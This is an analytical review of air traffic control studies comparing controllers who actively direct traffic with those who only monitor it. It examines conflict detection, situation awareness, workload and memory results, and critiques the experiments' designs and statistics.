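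The controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts. According to Claudatos, they missed more of them in heavy traffic, and their average advance notification time was shorter. They also reported higher workload. Conflicts involve pairs of aircraft, and n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 11 to 17 aircraft therefore increases traffic by about half but multiplies the number of pairs by about two and a half, from 55 to 136. Controllers don't check every pair, since altitude and direction rule many out, but this increase may help explain why detection might deteriorate quickly.

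Adding conflicts did not raise the workload ratings, but it made controllers slower to respond to handoffs. Conflicts and self-separation events always occurred together in this design, so either could have caused the delay. Controllers may spend as long watching two aircraft that are about to resolve a conflict themselves as two that are not.

The experiment is good evidence that purely passive controllers find heavy traffic difficult. It does not show whether they would have done better or worse with active control, because nobody in it controlled the traffic. Active control might not have helped, since active controllers also have more to keep track of when there are more aircraft, and issuing clearances takes time.

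### Giving controllers more information

In *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000) reasoned that if the main problem with free flight is that aircraft become unpredictable, a better display might fix it. They preferred to give controllers information about the traffic rather than rely on software to detect conflicts, because people can become complacent when they rely on automation.

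The experimenters added a small text window to the radar display. When an aircraft started a manoeuvre, the window showed its target altitude, heading or speed, and the entry disappeared once the aircraft reached that target. The window simulated a future data link from the aircraft's flight computer. Ten controllers from five centers each worked three runs with the window and three without it.

The controllers' role in this experiment was close to passive monitoring. They could warn pilots about traffic and suggest a manoeuvre but could not give ordinary instructions, and pilots could ignore the advice at their own risk. Controllers were to assume that pilots had traffic displays and were negotiating with each other on a radio frequency that controllers could not hear. The researchers scripted the pilots' manoeuvres so that conflicting aircraft stayed apart, except for one pair in each run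 that would lose separation unless the controller stepped in.

Controllers with the window knew much better which aircraft were following their advice. They tended to make fewer radio calls, perhaps because they could see that the pilots were already doing the right thing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their mental workload went up, probably because the window was one more thing to read. Different measures of situation awareness gave very different results, and the researchers drew no conclusion about which measure was valid.

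So the missing information was useful, at least for keeping track of what pilots were doing, but controllers had to match the intentions shown in a text window with the aircraft symbols on the map. Endsley and colleagues thought that integrating the window better with the radar display might help. The experiment provides little evidence of how much a passive role harms performance, since controllers had the same limited role with and without the window.

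After a series of experiments, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR) tried a more ambitious display. Pekela and Hilburn (1998), in *Air Traffic Controller Strategies in Resolving Free Flight Traffic Conflicts*, gave controllers the conflict warnings and suggested solutions that the aircraft's own systems would generate. They reported benefits for monitoring time and performance, and the controllers generally accepted the display. They left for later work how to train controllers for free flight and how controllers would respond when the system behaved abnormally.

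*Air-Ground Integration Experiment* (DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2002) gives more detail about the Dutch work. The controllers were military and had both an ordinary radar display and a prototype of the display that pilots would use. The prototype showed the traffic from above in one half of the screen and from the side in the other. Controllers relied more on the side view, which makes sense if altitude is the hard part of the judgement. They used the prototype more during conflicts, but tended to return to the ordinary display when traffic was heavy.

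By this account, neither display had a clear advantage for detecting conflicts, so the benefits that Pekela and Hilburn reported do not show that controllers found more conflicts. Adding information may also not help when controllers are busy. In busy periods, when they might have been expected to need help most, they used the new display less and went back to the ordinary one, perhaps because the new display was unfamiliar or they had no time for a second screen.

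### Sharing separation with pilots

In most of these simulations, the people playing the pilots worked from scripts, but DiMeo and colleagues tested controllers and pilots together. In a trial that ended in February 2000, twelve controllers at an FAA laboratory in New Jersey handled traffic in two sectors of the Memphis center, while six pilots flew a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Each run had 16 planned conflicts, eight per sector, between aircraft converging at acute angles.

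There were again four conditions. The first was current operations, and the second kept the current rules but gave pilots a traffic display with conflict alerts. The other two shifted responsibility for separation towards the pilots, by different amounts. Because the second condition added only the display, the researchers could distinguish the display's effects from those of the shift in responsibility. Controllers also had a tool, the User Request Evaluation Tool, which predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions.

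This trial comes closer than the others to comparing roles, since the controllers worked under both ordinary and shared responsibility. It is still a poor test of passive monitoring, because controllers who became uncomfortable with a passive role could cancel free flight and take back responsibility. They preferred to resolve conflicts earlier than the pilots did, and tended to cancel when they thought the pilots were waiting too long.

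Controllers reported more workload under shared separation and worried about safety. Pilots liked it, especially the version that gave them the most responsibility, and rated it safer than current operations. The researchers concluded that safety had not suffered. Pilots and controllers may have disagreed partly because their jobs differ. A pilot watches the conflict that involves their own aircraft and can wait, while a controller who waits must keep rechecking that pair while handling all the other aircraft.

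These controllers often responded to the dilemma that Dekker and Woods described by intervening early. If real controllers did the same, free flight would lose some of its benefits, but fewer conflicts would have to be resolved at the last minute.

The controllers rated their situation awareness as high in every condition. Those ratings deserve some caution, because the Jacksonville controllers had also seen no change in their own performance while supervisors thought it had declined. More importantly, both pilots and controllers had software that warned them about conflicts, so the trial cannot show how soon a controller would notice one without help.

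### How unknown intentions could delay detection

Nearly all of these studies changed what controllers knew about pilots' intentions, or left it uncertain. Without that information, even a fully alert controller can be late to report a conflict.

Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 27,000 feet and another starts climbing from 23,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, on a track that will bring it within 5 miles of the first in about three minutes. The climbing pilot may level off at 25,000 feet, which is safe, or continue to 31,000, in which case vertical separation drops below 1,000 feet as the aircraft passes 26,000, three minutes after the climb began.

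A controller who knows that the pilot is climbing to 31,000 feet can report the conflict at once, with 180 seconds of advance notification time. Without that knowledge, a controller sees the same climb on the radar but can't be certain of the conflict until the aircraft passes 25,000 feet without levelling off. A controller who waits for that certainty has only 60 seconds left, and so loses two minutes of warning without any lapse of attention or memory.

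The second controller could report the pair earlier as a precaution, but would raise a false alarm whenever the aircraft levelled off. Self-separation adds another uncertainty, because even when two aircraft are plainly converging, the pilots may have seen each other and be about to manoeuvre. Waiting to report the conflict is then reasonable, though it looks like slow detection in the data.

A controller who had cleared the climbing aircraft to 25,000 feet would know where it should stop climbing, and the clearance would have prevented the conflict. Controllers who cannot issue clearances therefore also tend to have less information.

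The cleanest evidence on this point comes from comparing the last two conditions at Jacksonville. Pilots could deviate freely in both, but in one they announced each deviation as they began it. The two controllers in the example differ in almost exactly this way. The unannounced condition had more separation losses than the other three conditions combined, as one would expect if controllers lose time when pilots don't announce deviations. But the numbers were small, and neither the workload ratings nor the supervisors' ratings differed reliably between the two conditions. Endsley and colleagues also did not report how early the controllers spotted each conflict.

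The experiment with the text window gives some further support, because the window improved controllers' awareness of what aircraft were doing without changing their authority. However, the window showed a manoeuvre only once it had begun, while an active controller usually knows about it beforehand, having approved or ordered it. A passive controller with the window would still be at a disadvantage, because of having less information rather than paying less attention.

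## The FAA comparison of controlling and monitoring, 1999

Willems and Truitt had the same controllers direct traffic in some runs and only watch it in others. The aircraft they watched were following an expert controller's instructions. Any difference between the runs should therefore depend more on the controllers' role than it did in the free-flight simulations, where pilots made their own choices and were harder to predict.

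### Two roles in a fictional sector

Sixteen controllers from twelve en-route centers took part, and they had been fully qualified for an average of nine years. They worked a fictional sector called Genera High, which started at 24,000 feet and had four one-way airways. The nearby airports were named Uptown, Midtown and Downtown so that controllers from anywhere in the country could learn the map quickly. Each controller did four practice runs of 40 minutes and then four test runs of 30 minutes.

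The test runs combined two roles with two levels of traffic. An aircraft entered about every two minutes in light traffic and about every minute in heavy traffic. The order of the four runs varied between controllers.

In the controlling runs, the controllers worked as they would on the job, with three people playing the pilots. In the monitoring runs, they watched recorded traffic that the expert had controlled. Handoffs and data block updates were automatic, and the controllers did not talk to pilots, but they could still call up routes and other aids on the display. Willems and Truitt told them only to monitor the traffic, keeping the instructions vague on purpose to see how they would behave. Nobody asked them to report conflicts, so they had even less to do than the controllers in Duley and colleagues' experiment, who announced conflicts and managed handoffs.

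During each run, an experimenter asked the controller six SPAM questions by telephone, three about the present and three about the future. Controllers rated their workload on the ATWIT scale and wore a head-mounted eye tracker. Afterwards they took a memory test and filled in a questionnaire.

| Average result | Monitoring, light traffic | Monitoring, heavy traffic | Controlling, light traffic | Controlling, heavy traffic |
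|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to answer questions about the present | 2.71 | 6.21 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Seconds to answer questions about the future | 4.17 | 3.80 | 3.83 | 4.23 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 2.38 | 3.04 | 3.91 | 6.35 |
| Data blocks placed correctly from memory | 52.0% | 36.9% | 64.1% | 43.3% |
| Controllers' rating of their own awareness (1 to 10) | 6.75 | 7.38 | 7.31 | 6.19 |

### Slow answers in one condition

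Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring heavy traffic as in any other condition. The difference between monitoring and controlling in heavy traffic was statistically very clear (F(1,47) = 26.8, p < .001). In light traffic, controllers were about half a second faster when monitoring, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .31). According to the report's abstract, awareness was lower under monitoring, but on this measure that was true only in heavy traffic.

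In heavy traffic, the controllers needed longer to find the answer when monitoring than when controlling, although they apparently had time to spare. They picked up the telephone sooner when monitoring and rated their workload less than half as high. Being busy can also slow SPAM answers, but these results make it a poor explanation here.

The statistics are weaker than they look, however, because the test treated 48 answers (three from each of 16 controllers) as if they came from 48 people, which produced the 47 in F(1,47). The tests in the Jacksonville experiment had the same weakness.

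The more serious problem is that each condition had its own scenario and questions, which were the same for every controller. The finding therefore rests on three questions about one stretch of recorded traffic. If one of them concerned an aircraft that was hard to find on the display, it would have slowed responses only in that condition. Willems and Truitt checked that the questions took equally long to read out, but this doesn't show that they were equally hard to answer. Swapping the scenarios between roles for half the controllers would have avoided this problem.

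The three analyses of the SPAM data also covered only how long controllers took to answer, although two experts had marked each answer right or wrong. Controllers who were monitoring may have been slower partly because they were more careful.

Answer times may also not capture everything that matters about awareness. When they were controlling, controllers answered questions about the present equally fast in light and heavy traffic. But the two experts who watched these runs rated the controllers' awareness at 5.3 out of 8 in light traffic and 4.0 in heavy traffic, and the controllers also felt less aware in heavy traffic. Willems and Truitt acknowledge that observers may expect performance to suffer when traffic is heavy, so the experts could be wrong. Or SPAM may have missed a real decline in the controlling runs.

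### Less work, and no sense of having lost anything

Controllers rated monitoring as easier than controlling in both light traffic (F(1,15) = 18.9) and heavy traffic (F(1,15) = 95.0, both p ≤ .001). This is the opposite of what Krol concluded in 1971, but lower ratings were to be expected here because the controllers had no pilots to talk to and no decisions to make when monitoring. Their ratings rose from 5.0 after the first five minutes to about 7 by the end when they controlled heavy traffic, but stayed near 2.7 throughout when they monitored.

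Participants also responded slightly sooner to the tone that prompted a rating when they were monitoring (2.5 seconds) than when they were controlling (3.8 seconds). They were evidently not so inattentive while monitoring that they missed the tone, so the automatic score of 10 for a missed rating is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

Controllers rated their own awareness on a questionnaire. Averaged over both traffic levels, their ratings hardly differed between controlling and monitoring (p = .51). In heavy traffic, they rated their awareness higher when monitoring (7.38) than when controlling (6.19), even though they took twice as long to answer questions about what was in front of them when monitoring. The interaction between role and traffic level (p = .023) missed the stricter threshold that Willems and Truitt had set because they were testing several questions at once. The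 ratings are therefore better evidence that controllers noticed no loss of awareness when monitoring than that they felt better informed.

A controller who feels fully aware has no reason to ask for help or look harder. Willems and Truitt warned that monitoring might give controllers a false sense of good awareness, and urged designers to consider how to keep them involved.

A lack of feedback is one likely reason for the false feeling. A controller who forgets an aircraft while controlling soon hears from its pilot or finds a conflict that needs fixing. In the monitoring runs, the expert had already dealt with the traffic, so a controller could lose track of half of it without anything going wrong. Controllers may also have judged their awareness against the little that the job required. If so, a high rating would be a bad guide to whether they could take over, even though it was not exactly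 a mistake.

The comparison uses group averages, so it does not show that the slowest individuals were also the most confident. It also depends on answer times being a fair measure of awareness. If three awkward questions caused the delay, the only remaining evidence for a gap between felt and measured awareness is the memory test.

### Placing the data blocks

At the end of each run, the display showed the final position of every aircraft, with the data blocks removed and collected in a tray at the bottom. The controllers had to move each block back to its aircraft. They had no time limit and were told to guess when unsure.

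The controllers placed more blocks correctly after controlling than after monitoring. The advantage was 12 percentage points in light traffic and 6 in heavy traffic, and the overall effect of role was significant (F(1,12) = 5.9, p = .031). Heavy traffic lowered the scores more than monitoring did. The analysis apparently includes only 13 of the 16 controllers.

The result agrees with Rantanen's finding that students remembered headings better after directing the traffic themselves. The answer times suggest that monitoring is harmless until traffic gets heavy, but the memory gap was, if anything, larger in light traffic. The gap did not differ significantly between light and heavy traffic (p = .52), so the memory test does not support the idea that monitors lose awareness only when traffic is heavy.

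Willems and Truitt thought that active involvement led to deeper processing. They also suggested that controllers who were monitoring had less motivation to make plans, since pilots would follow them only by accident. If motivation was the cause, the vague instructions may have exaggerated the loss. A controller who must report conflicts has a reason to look ahead even when unable to issue clearances.

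A simpler explanation is that controllers may have remembered more after controlling because they had heard the call signs more often, rather than because they had made the decisions. Data blocks carry call signs, and controllers who are working traffic say and hear them constantly, but the monitoring runs had no radio traffic. The routine telephone calls from neighbouring sectors also differed. In the heavy controlling run, a caller might ask for United 422 at 33,000 feet, which draws attention to one aircraft. In the heavy monitoring run, the calls concerned a navigation beacon that was out of service, a runway closed for mowing and a forest fire. Letting the monitors listen to the expert's radio calls would have helped to separate the two explanations.

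### Where the controllers looked

Eye movements gave no obvious sign that controllers stopped looking when monitoring, which could have explained a loss of awareness. Controllers made about 2,800 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per run in both roles, and the average fixation lasted 436 milliseconds when monitoring and 426 when controlling. Blinks and pupil size did not differ reliably either. The radar display and the flight strips together received 92% of fixations.

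People's glances at the area of the screen where they entered commands lasted longer when they were controlling (479 milliseconds) than when they were monitoring (374 milliseconds), as did their glances at the map above the radar. This is mostly because they had commands to enter when controlling.

Willems and Truitt go further in one passage, where they take shorter fixations on the radar display as a sign that controllers process less information when monitoring. But in their tables, fixations on aircraft and data blocks were 8 to 17 milliseconds longer under monitoring. That difference is too small to support much of a theory either way.

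The most interesting eye-movement result was that, in heavy traffic, controllers looked at things in a more predictable order when monitoring than when controlling. The researchers measured this with an index that, by their description, is zero when the order is random and rises as it becomes more predictable. The index was the same for both roles in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it was 0.135 for monitoring and 0.121 for controlling (F(1,15) = 24.6, p < .001). They suspected that monitors let events on the screen guide their eyes in a fairly fixed routine, while active controllers looked for whatever their plans required.

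That is plausible, but the formula in the report's appendix does not match the description:

index = Σ pᵢ × [Σ pᵢⱼ × log₂(pᵢⱼ)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of looking at object i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from object i to object j. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this formula cannot produce the positive values in the tables. Measures of this kind usually have a minus sign in front, which would allow positive values, but a higher value would then mean a less predictable order. The order of looking probably differed between the roles in heavy traffic, but it is less certain which role had the more orderly scan.

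### Watching an expert's traffic

With recorded traffic, every controller sees the same aircraft in the monitoring runs, and the experimenter doesn't have to invent how pilots would behave under rules that don't exist yet. The National Research Council argued in 1998 that losing authority and information may affect controllers similarly whether pilots or automation take over, which gives some support for using recorded traffic to imitate free flight.

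But a competent controller with the whole sector in view was managing this traffic. The closest real equivalent to the monitoring task is sitting behind a colleague and watching, which en-route controllers do during training and recertification. Someone watching an expert can usually guess why an aircraft has turned, because they would probably have turned it too. Pilots who separate themselves each see only a small part of the picture, and may choose manoeuvres that no controller would. The data blocks also updated automatically in the monitoring runs, which may have made up for some of the missing radio calls. Monitoring real free flight would therefore probably be harder than monitoring in this experiment.

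For the same reason, the experiment may be more relevant to supervising reliable automation than to free flight. In both the experiment and supervised automation, a competent person or system handles the traffic, and the monitor's awareness makes no difference until that person or system fails. However, nothing failed in these runs and no controller had to take over, so the experiment did not measure what harm the reduced awareness would have done.

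The thirty-minute runs were also too short to show the kind of decline that Thackray and Touchstone found in the second hour of watching. Six questions, three other telephone calls and six workload ratings gave these controllers something to respond to every two minutes on average. Controllers might well do worse during long, quiet monitoring. But the short runs make boredom a less likely cause of the differences that appeared.

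### What the future questions leave out

Conflict detection depends on projection, so the questions about the future should be the most relevant. Response times to these questions were practically identical in the two roles (F(1,47) = 0.01, p = .92). The published error term gives a margin of roughly one second either way for the average difference between roles, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated answers from the same people. A general slowdown of three seconds, like the one for present questions in heavy traffic, would have been easy to detect.

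The result could mean that monitoring leaves the most important part of awareness intact. In the simulations by Durso and colleagues, only good answers about the future were correlated with keeping up with the work, so the controllers in the FAA study may have lost a less useful kind of awareness.

When monitoring heavy traffic, controllers took 3.8 seconds to answer questions about the future and 6.2 seconds to answer questions about the present in the same run. This is odd, because to work out which aircraft will reach a beacon first, a controller has to find both aircraft and compare their positions and speeds. That should take at least as long as finding both and reading off which is higher. Controllers may have been keeping track of where aircraft were going while neglecting simple facts about them, but it seems at least as likely that the three questions about the present in that scenario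 were unusually hard.

Only three of the twelve future questions were about whether two aircraft would come into conflict. The others were about, for instance, which of two aircraft would leave the sector first or reach its final altitude first. All twelve specified which aircraft to consider. In real traffic, controllers have to notice for themselves which of the many possible pairs deserves a closer look, and that is much of the difficulty. A controller could answer every future question promptly and still overlook a conflict between two aircraft that weren't in any question. Testing for that requires putting conflicts into the traffic and measuring how long controllers take to report them, as Metzger and Parasuraman did.

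## The Metzger and Parasuraman experiment, 2001

In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, published in *Human Factors*, Metzger and Parasuraman compared passive monitoring with active control. Controllers missed about the same number of conflicts in both roles, but in heavy traffic they reported the conflicts they detected almost two minutes later when monitoring than when controlling.

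An online summary of the paper, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), gives the exact figures, and Claudatos describes the same pattern of results without the numbers. These figures are second-hand and may contain errors, but they are consistent with each other wherever they can be checked arithmetically.

### Rotated traffic

Certified controllers used a medium-fidelity simulator in four conditions, which combined active control or passive monitoring with moderate or heavy traffic. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17, as in Duley and colleagues' experiment. The aircraft flew under free-flight procedures, without the airways that controllers were used to.

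In both roles, the controllers looked for conflicts and did routine tasks such as handoffs. Under active control, they also resolved conflicts by issuing clearances, and they could direct aircraft at any other time. When monitoring, they clicked a button to report a conflict and could do nothing more about it. They still had specific tasks, unlike the monitors in Willems and Truitt's experiment, who were told just to watch.

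Metzger and Parasuraman used the same two scenarios, one for each traffic load, in both roles, so that harder conflicts in one role could not explain slower detection. A conflict may be harder to spot because the aircraft converge at an awkward angle or because something else needs attention at the same moment. They disguised the repetition by rotating the sector boundaries, routes, call signs and waypoints (the named points that define a route). For example, two aircraft that met at right angles in the north of the sector in one run might do so in the east in another, after the same number of minutes and with the same traffic around them.

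This fixes the most serious problem in Willems and Truitt's experiment, where the traffic and questions differed between conditions. Unpredictable pilots are also unlikely to explain any difference between roles, because the scripted pilots were equally unpredictable in both.

However, the traffic stays the same only until the controller issues a clearance. An active controller who moves an aircraft to a quieter altitude has fewer pairs to check afterwards, and may have removed a conflict scripted for later. Hoekstra (2002), in *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*, describes controllers simplifying traffic like this on purpose. They keep two aircraft on the same airway at different altitudes, even when neither will overtake the other, so that they don't have to keep watching the pair, as a monitor would have to.

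Some of the advantage of active control may therefore come from easier traffic later in the run. That would be a real advantage of the role, but it would have little to do with attention or memory, and making monitors more alert would not give it to them.

### Eighteen controllers or fourteen

The paper's abstract lists eighteen controllers, while *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* lists fourteen. The percentages of missed conflicts suggest that the analysis used fourteen. Controllers missed 65.18% of conflicts in heavy traffic and 14.73% in moderate traffic, which match 146 and 33 out of 224. If fourteen controllers each did one run in each of the two roles, with eight conflicts per run, they would have seen 14 × 2 × 8 = 224 conflicts at each traffic load. No plausible number of conflicts gives 65.18% with eighteen controllers. The simplest explanation is that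 eighteen took part and the researchers left four out of the analysis, though the percentages can't show why.

The figure of eight conflicts per run is less certain. Some types of event were easier to miss than others, and if the researchers averaged the percentages for each type, fewer events could have produced the same decimals. Each run probably contained eight conflicts or fewer.

### Later, but not less often

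| Average result | Active control | Passive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification time | 250.85 seconds | 197.12 seconds |
| Altitudes recalled correctly | 16.67% | 6.25% |

For the conflicts they caught, monitors gave 53.73 seconds less warning on average than active controllers. Misses depended on the traffic load and the type of event, with no statistically significant difference between roles. According to the abstract, heavy traffic and passive control both degraded conflict detection, which a reader could easily misread to mean that monitors missed more conflicts.

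That average hides a large difference between traffic loads. In heavy traffic the gap was 117.51 seconds. If the two loads count equally, the gap in moderate traffic must have been:

2 × 53.73 − 117.51 = −10.05 seconds

If the two traffic levels are weighted equally, monitors reported conflicts about 10 seconds earlier than active controllers in moderate traffic. Equal weighting is usual in this kind of analysis, and the result fits the summary's statement that monitoring had no disadvantage there. But if the averages pooled every detected conflict, moderate traffic would count for more, because controllers caught far more conflicts in it. Monitors would then have reported conflicts about 28 seconds later than active controllers. The calculation is therefore weak evidence of which group was faster in moderate traffic. The gap in heavy traffic is several times larger under either assumption.

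The experiment found no difference in misses, but the monitors might really have been somewhat worse or somewhat better than the active controllers without the experiment detecting it. With eight conflicts in each run, the comparison in heavy traffic would cover 112 conflicts per role, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 12 percentage points between two samples of that size.

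Traffic load had a much clearer effect on misses. Adding six aircraft raised them from about one conflict in seven to almost two in three, including among active controllers. Controllers do not miss that many conflicts on the job, so either the heavy condition was far harder than normal work, or some events scored as misses would have ended safely. For instance, an active controller can remove a conflict without ever noticing it, by issuing a clearance for some other reason.

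### What two minutes are worth

Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots. In 117.51 seconds they cover:

900 × 117.51 ÷ 3,600 = 29.4 nautical miles

This is almost six times the 5 miles they must keep between them. The figure is about 21 miles for two aircraft crossing at right angles at the same speeds, and only 1 mile for one aircraft overtaking another by 30 knots. The lost time matters in all three cases, however, because the controller has to choose a clearance, the pilot has to hear and repeat it, and the aircraft has to respond.

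The size of the manoeuvre also depends on the time left. Hoekstra describes how to calculate it for aircraft that separate themselves. The distance an aircraft must shift its path, divided by the time remaining, gives a speed that is added to the aircraft's present motion. Suppose the two head-on aircraft would pass 2 miles apart, so one must move 3 miles further sideways.

| Time left | Sideways speed needed | Turn at 450 knots |
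|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 45 knots | 6 degrees |
| 2 minutes | 90 knots | 11 degrees |
| 1 minute | 180 knots | 22 degrees |
| 30 seconds | 360 knots | 39 degrees |

How serious the gap is depends on how much warning the controllers monitoring heavy traffic still gave. An aircraft that loses two minutes of a four-minute warning needs only a slightly larger turn, but one that loses two minutes of a two-and-a-half-minute warning may not be able to complete its turn in time.

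The published averages set an upper limit on the monitors' average warning time in heavy traffic. Controllers gave about 224 seconds of warning across all four conditions, and less in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic, so the heavy-traffic average must be below 224 seconds. The monitors' average was below the heavy-traffic average by half of the 117.51-second gap, which makes it less than 165 seconds (again assuming that the conditions count equally). Hoekstra puts the minimum for resolving an exactly head-on conflict with a comfortable turn at about three minutes, so on average, monitors in heavy traffic reported conflicts too late for that solution. They still had time for a vertical one, since an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet a minute gains the required 1,000 feet in one minute.

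The summary also states that controllers in heavy traffic took "almost twice as long" to detect a conflict when monitoring. That ratio depends on when timing starts. If a conflict becomes visible six minutes before separation is lost, a controller who reports it with 240 seconds left has taken 120 seconds, and one who reports it 117.51 seconds later has taken about twice as long. If the conflict becomes visible ten minutes ahead, the same reports come after 360 and 478 seconds, and the second takes only about a third longer than the first. The difference in seconds is the same in both cases, so it is safer to cite.

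### The conflicts that drop out

In heavy traffic, controllers reported about a third of the conflicts. The average notification time covers only that third, because unreported conflicts have no notification time.

Averaging advance notice over only the detected conflicts can distort a comparison between roles. Suppose an active controller catches two easy conflicts, each 300 seconds ahead, and misses a hard one. A monitor catches the same two equally early and also catches the hard one, 60 seconds ahead. The active controller averages 300 seconds and the monitor 220, although the monitor did at least as well on every conflict.

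This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Monitors would have had to catch considerably more of the hard, late conflicts or fewer of the easy, early ones. Missing the easy ones would itself be a disadvantage of monitoring, and catching many more of the hard ones should have given the monitors noticeably fewer misses. But the two roles could have caught similar numbers of conflicts in a different mixture, which might explain part of the gap.

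The fourteen controllers also made few detections in heavy traffic. If each run had eight conflicts, they made about 78, or fewer than three per person in each role, so one unusually early or late report can considerably change a person's average notification time. A controller who detected no conflicts in one of the heavy runs had no notification time for that run, and the usual analysis for this design excludes such a person completely.

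The rotated scenarios could help avoid this problem because every conflict in a monitoring run has a counterpart in an active run. Researchers could compare reports of the same conflict in the two roles and treat a miss as a conflict still unreported when time ran out, much as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The clearances can alter later conflicts, which complicates the matching, but the first few conflicts in each run should be nearly identical.

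### Noticing late and reporting late

The button records when a monitor decides to report a conflict, which may be well after the monitor first suspects one. The summary mentions the button only for monitoring and does not specify how the researchers timed detections under active control. The times are comparable if active controllers used the same button, but if the researchers used the moment of the clearance instead, they were timing a different event.

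The error could go in either direction. A clearance comes after the controller has noticed the conflict and chosen a solution, so using it to time detection would make active controllers look slower than they were, and the true gap would be larger than 117.51 seconds. But controllers also issue clearances as a precaution, before they are sure of a conflict, and the researchers would then have counted an early guess as an early detection.

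Even with identical buttons, active controllers have more reason than monitors to respond early. An active controller who identifies a conflict early can resolve it and stop thinking about it, while a monitor who reports it early gains nothing and risks a false alarm if the aircraft turn out to be safe. Edwards, Homola and colleagues, in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, suggest that controllers with spare capacity may deliberately let a situation develop before confirming a conflict, to avoid moving aircraft unnecessarily. When controllers are busier, they issue instructions sooner to keep ahead of the traffic.

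That account fits Metzger and Parasuraman's results rather well. Heavy traffic would push active controllers to act early, while monitors, who had no instructions to give, could keep waiting. The gap would then appear mainly in heavy traffic, as it did.

Controllers reported about the same workload in both roles, so monitors did not seem to have much spare capacity, which counts against the idea that they were deliberately waiting for certainty. Waiting is also dangerous with 17 aircraft to watch, because a controller may forget to return to the pair. False alarms could help show whether monitors were waiting or had lost track of the traffic, since only those who were waiting should have raised fewer than active controllers. Eye tracking could also show whether monitors had looked back and forth between the two aircraft long before they clicked.

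For an engineer designing a backup role, the distinction matters when choosing a remedy, though the immediate effect of a late warning may be much the same either way. Telling controllers to report suspicions early, with no penalty for false alarms, might recover most of the time lost to waiting, but would do little for a controller who had not noticed the conflict.

### Workload and memory

Both the NASA-TLX ratings and the objective measures showed higher workload in heavy traffic, but neither showed a reliable difference between active control and passive monitoring. This contradicts Willems and Truitt, whose controllers found monitoring much easier, but those controllers had no conflicts to report or handoffs to manage while monitoring.

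Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active control makes monitoring less demanding but adds the work of resolving conflicts, so the two effects cancel out. Krol's 1971 study had also found monitoring demanding. Alternatively, the work may have been so demanding in every condition that the ratings had little room to differ. With fourteen participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

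If workload really was equal, extra work doesn't explain the monitors' late reports, and having so little to do that they stopped paying attention probably doesn't either. Metzger and Parasuraman, according to Claudatos, preferred the explanation that active controllers were already engaged with the traffic and had built up a better picture of it. They called the difference the "cost of passive monitoring".

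The memory results give that explanation only modest support. Controllers recalled more altitudes after active control than after monitoring, but the difference was marginal. They placed fewer than 30% of aircraft correctly on the map, and their role made no difference. Rantanen's students had shown nearly the reverse, remembering headings better after directing traffic but not altitudes. Both results could be genuine, because approach controllers turn aircraft constantly while en-route controllers often separate them by altitude, and people may remember best whatever they have had to decide. But this way of reconciling the results was proposed only after they were known, and a small or nonexistent effect could also easily produce two studies that each show a difference on one measure and none on another.

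Even the active controllers got five out of six altitudes wrong, while the Atlanta controllers who only watched replays got 60% right for the aircraft they remembered. The tests must have differed in difficulty or scoring, so the scores are useful only for comparing roles within the same experiment.

### Controllers who were new to free flight

Metzger and Parasuraman acknowledged that the controllers, who were used to airways, were relatively new to unstructured traffic. They thought that practice might reduce the disadvantage of monitoring, and that people who already knew unstructured airspace, such as some military controllers, might show less of it.

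Both roles involved the same unfamiliar traffic, but its novelty could have hurt monitors more. An active controller can assign altitudes to make an untidy pattern familiar, while a monitor has to understand it as it is. The monitoring role was also new to the controllers, who had learned their profession by directing aircraft and had little experience of watching traffic they could not direct.

Practice would probably narrow the gap, so the experiment may overstate how much performance would drop among the first controllers to switch to monitoring. But if people learn to monitor partly by controlling, as Kessel and Wickens's results suggest, it may understate the drop among later controllers trained only to monitor.

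### Who should have the authority

Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that future systems leave authority over separation with the controller. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* describes their results as favouring an actively engaged controller, with software to help detect and resolve conflicts, over the passive monitor in RTCA's original plan. They reasoned that free flight was meant to fit more aircraft into the sky, and that monitors fell behind in heavy traffic. Dense traffic also leaves less time and room to recover from a late start.

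The argument holds if a controller is supposed to step in when pilots fail to separate themselves. Hoekstra's design, which the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory began developing in 1997 with NASA and the Dutch civil aviation authority, gives people on the ground no part in keeping aircraft separated. They would only manage traffic flow far in advance, so that it did not exceed the capacity of the airspace or the runways.

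Each aircraft would broadcast its position and velocity. Software in every cockpit would project the surrounding traffic five minutes ahead, warn the crew of a conflict and suggest a manoeuvre, assuming that the other aircraft would take no action. Because of the conflict's geometry, the two suggested manoeuvres would normally take the aircraft in opposite directions, so the crews would cooperate without having to negotiate. Each crew could choose a horizontal or a vertical manoeuvre, and any one of the four would resolve the conflict. If all four were blocked, the crews would still have the radio and TCAS, the existing cockpit system that gives last-minute warnings of a collision.

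Hoekstra also had doubts about unaided monitoring. A crew might find conflicts on a good traffic display, but they also have to fly the aircraft, and could have too much to do while climbing and too little while cruising. Detection is mostly calculation, so Hoekstra assigned it to software. Unlike Metzger and Parasuraman, who wanted to keep the controller busy, Hoekstra wanted to stop relying on a controller.

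Hoekstra's approach has an advantage in heavy traffic because no one has to watch the whole sector. A controller with 17 aircraft has 136 pairs to consider, while each crew considers only the 16 other aircraft. In simulations of busy Western European traffic on direct routes, Hoekstra found that each aircraft would have about one predicted loss of separation an hour. At that rate, 17 aircraft would produce eight or nine conflicts an hour for a controller, since every conflict involves two aircraft. Airline pilots in the laboratory's flight simulator worked with three times the average traffic density and up to nine conflicts an hour. Hoekstra reported that they coped safely and that the system could handle much denser traffic than central control.

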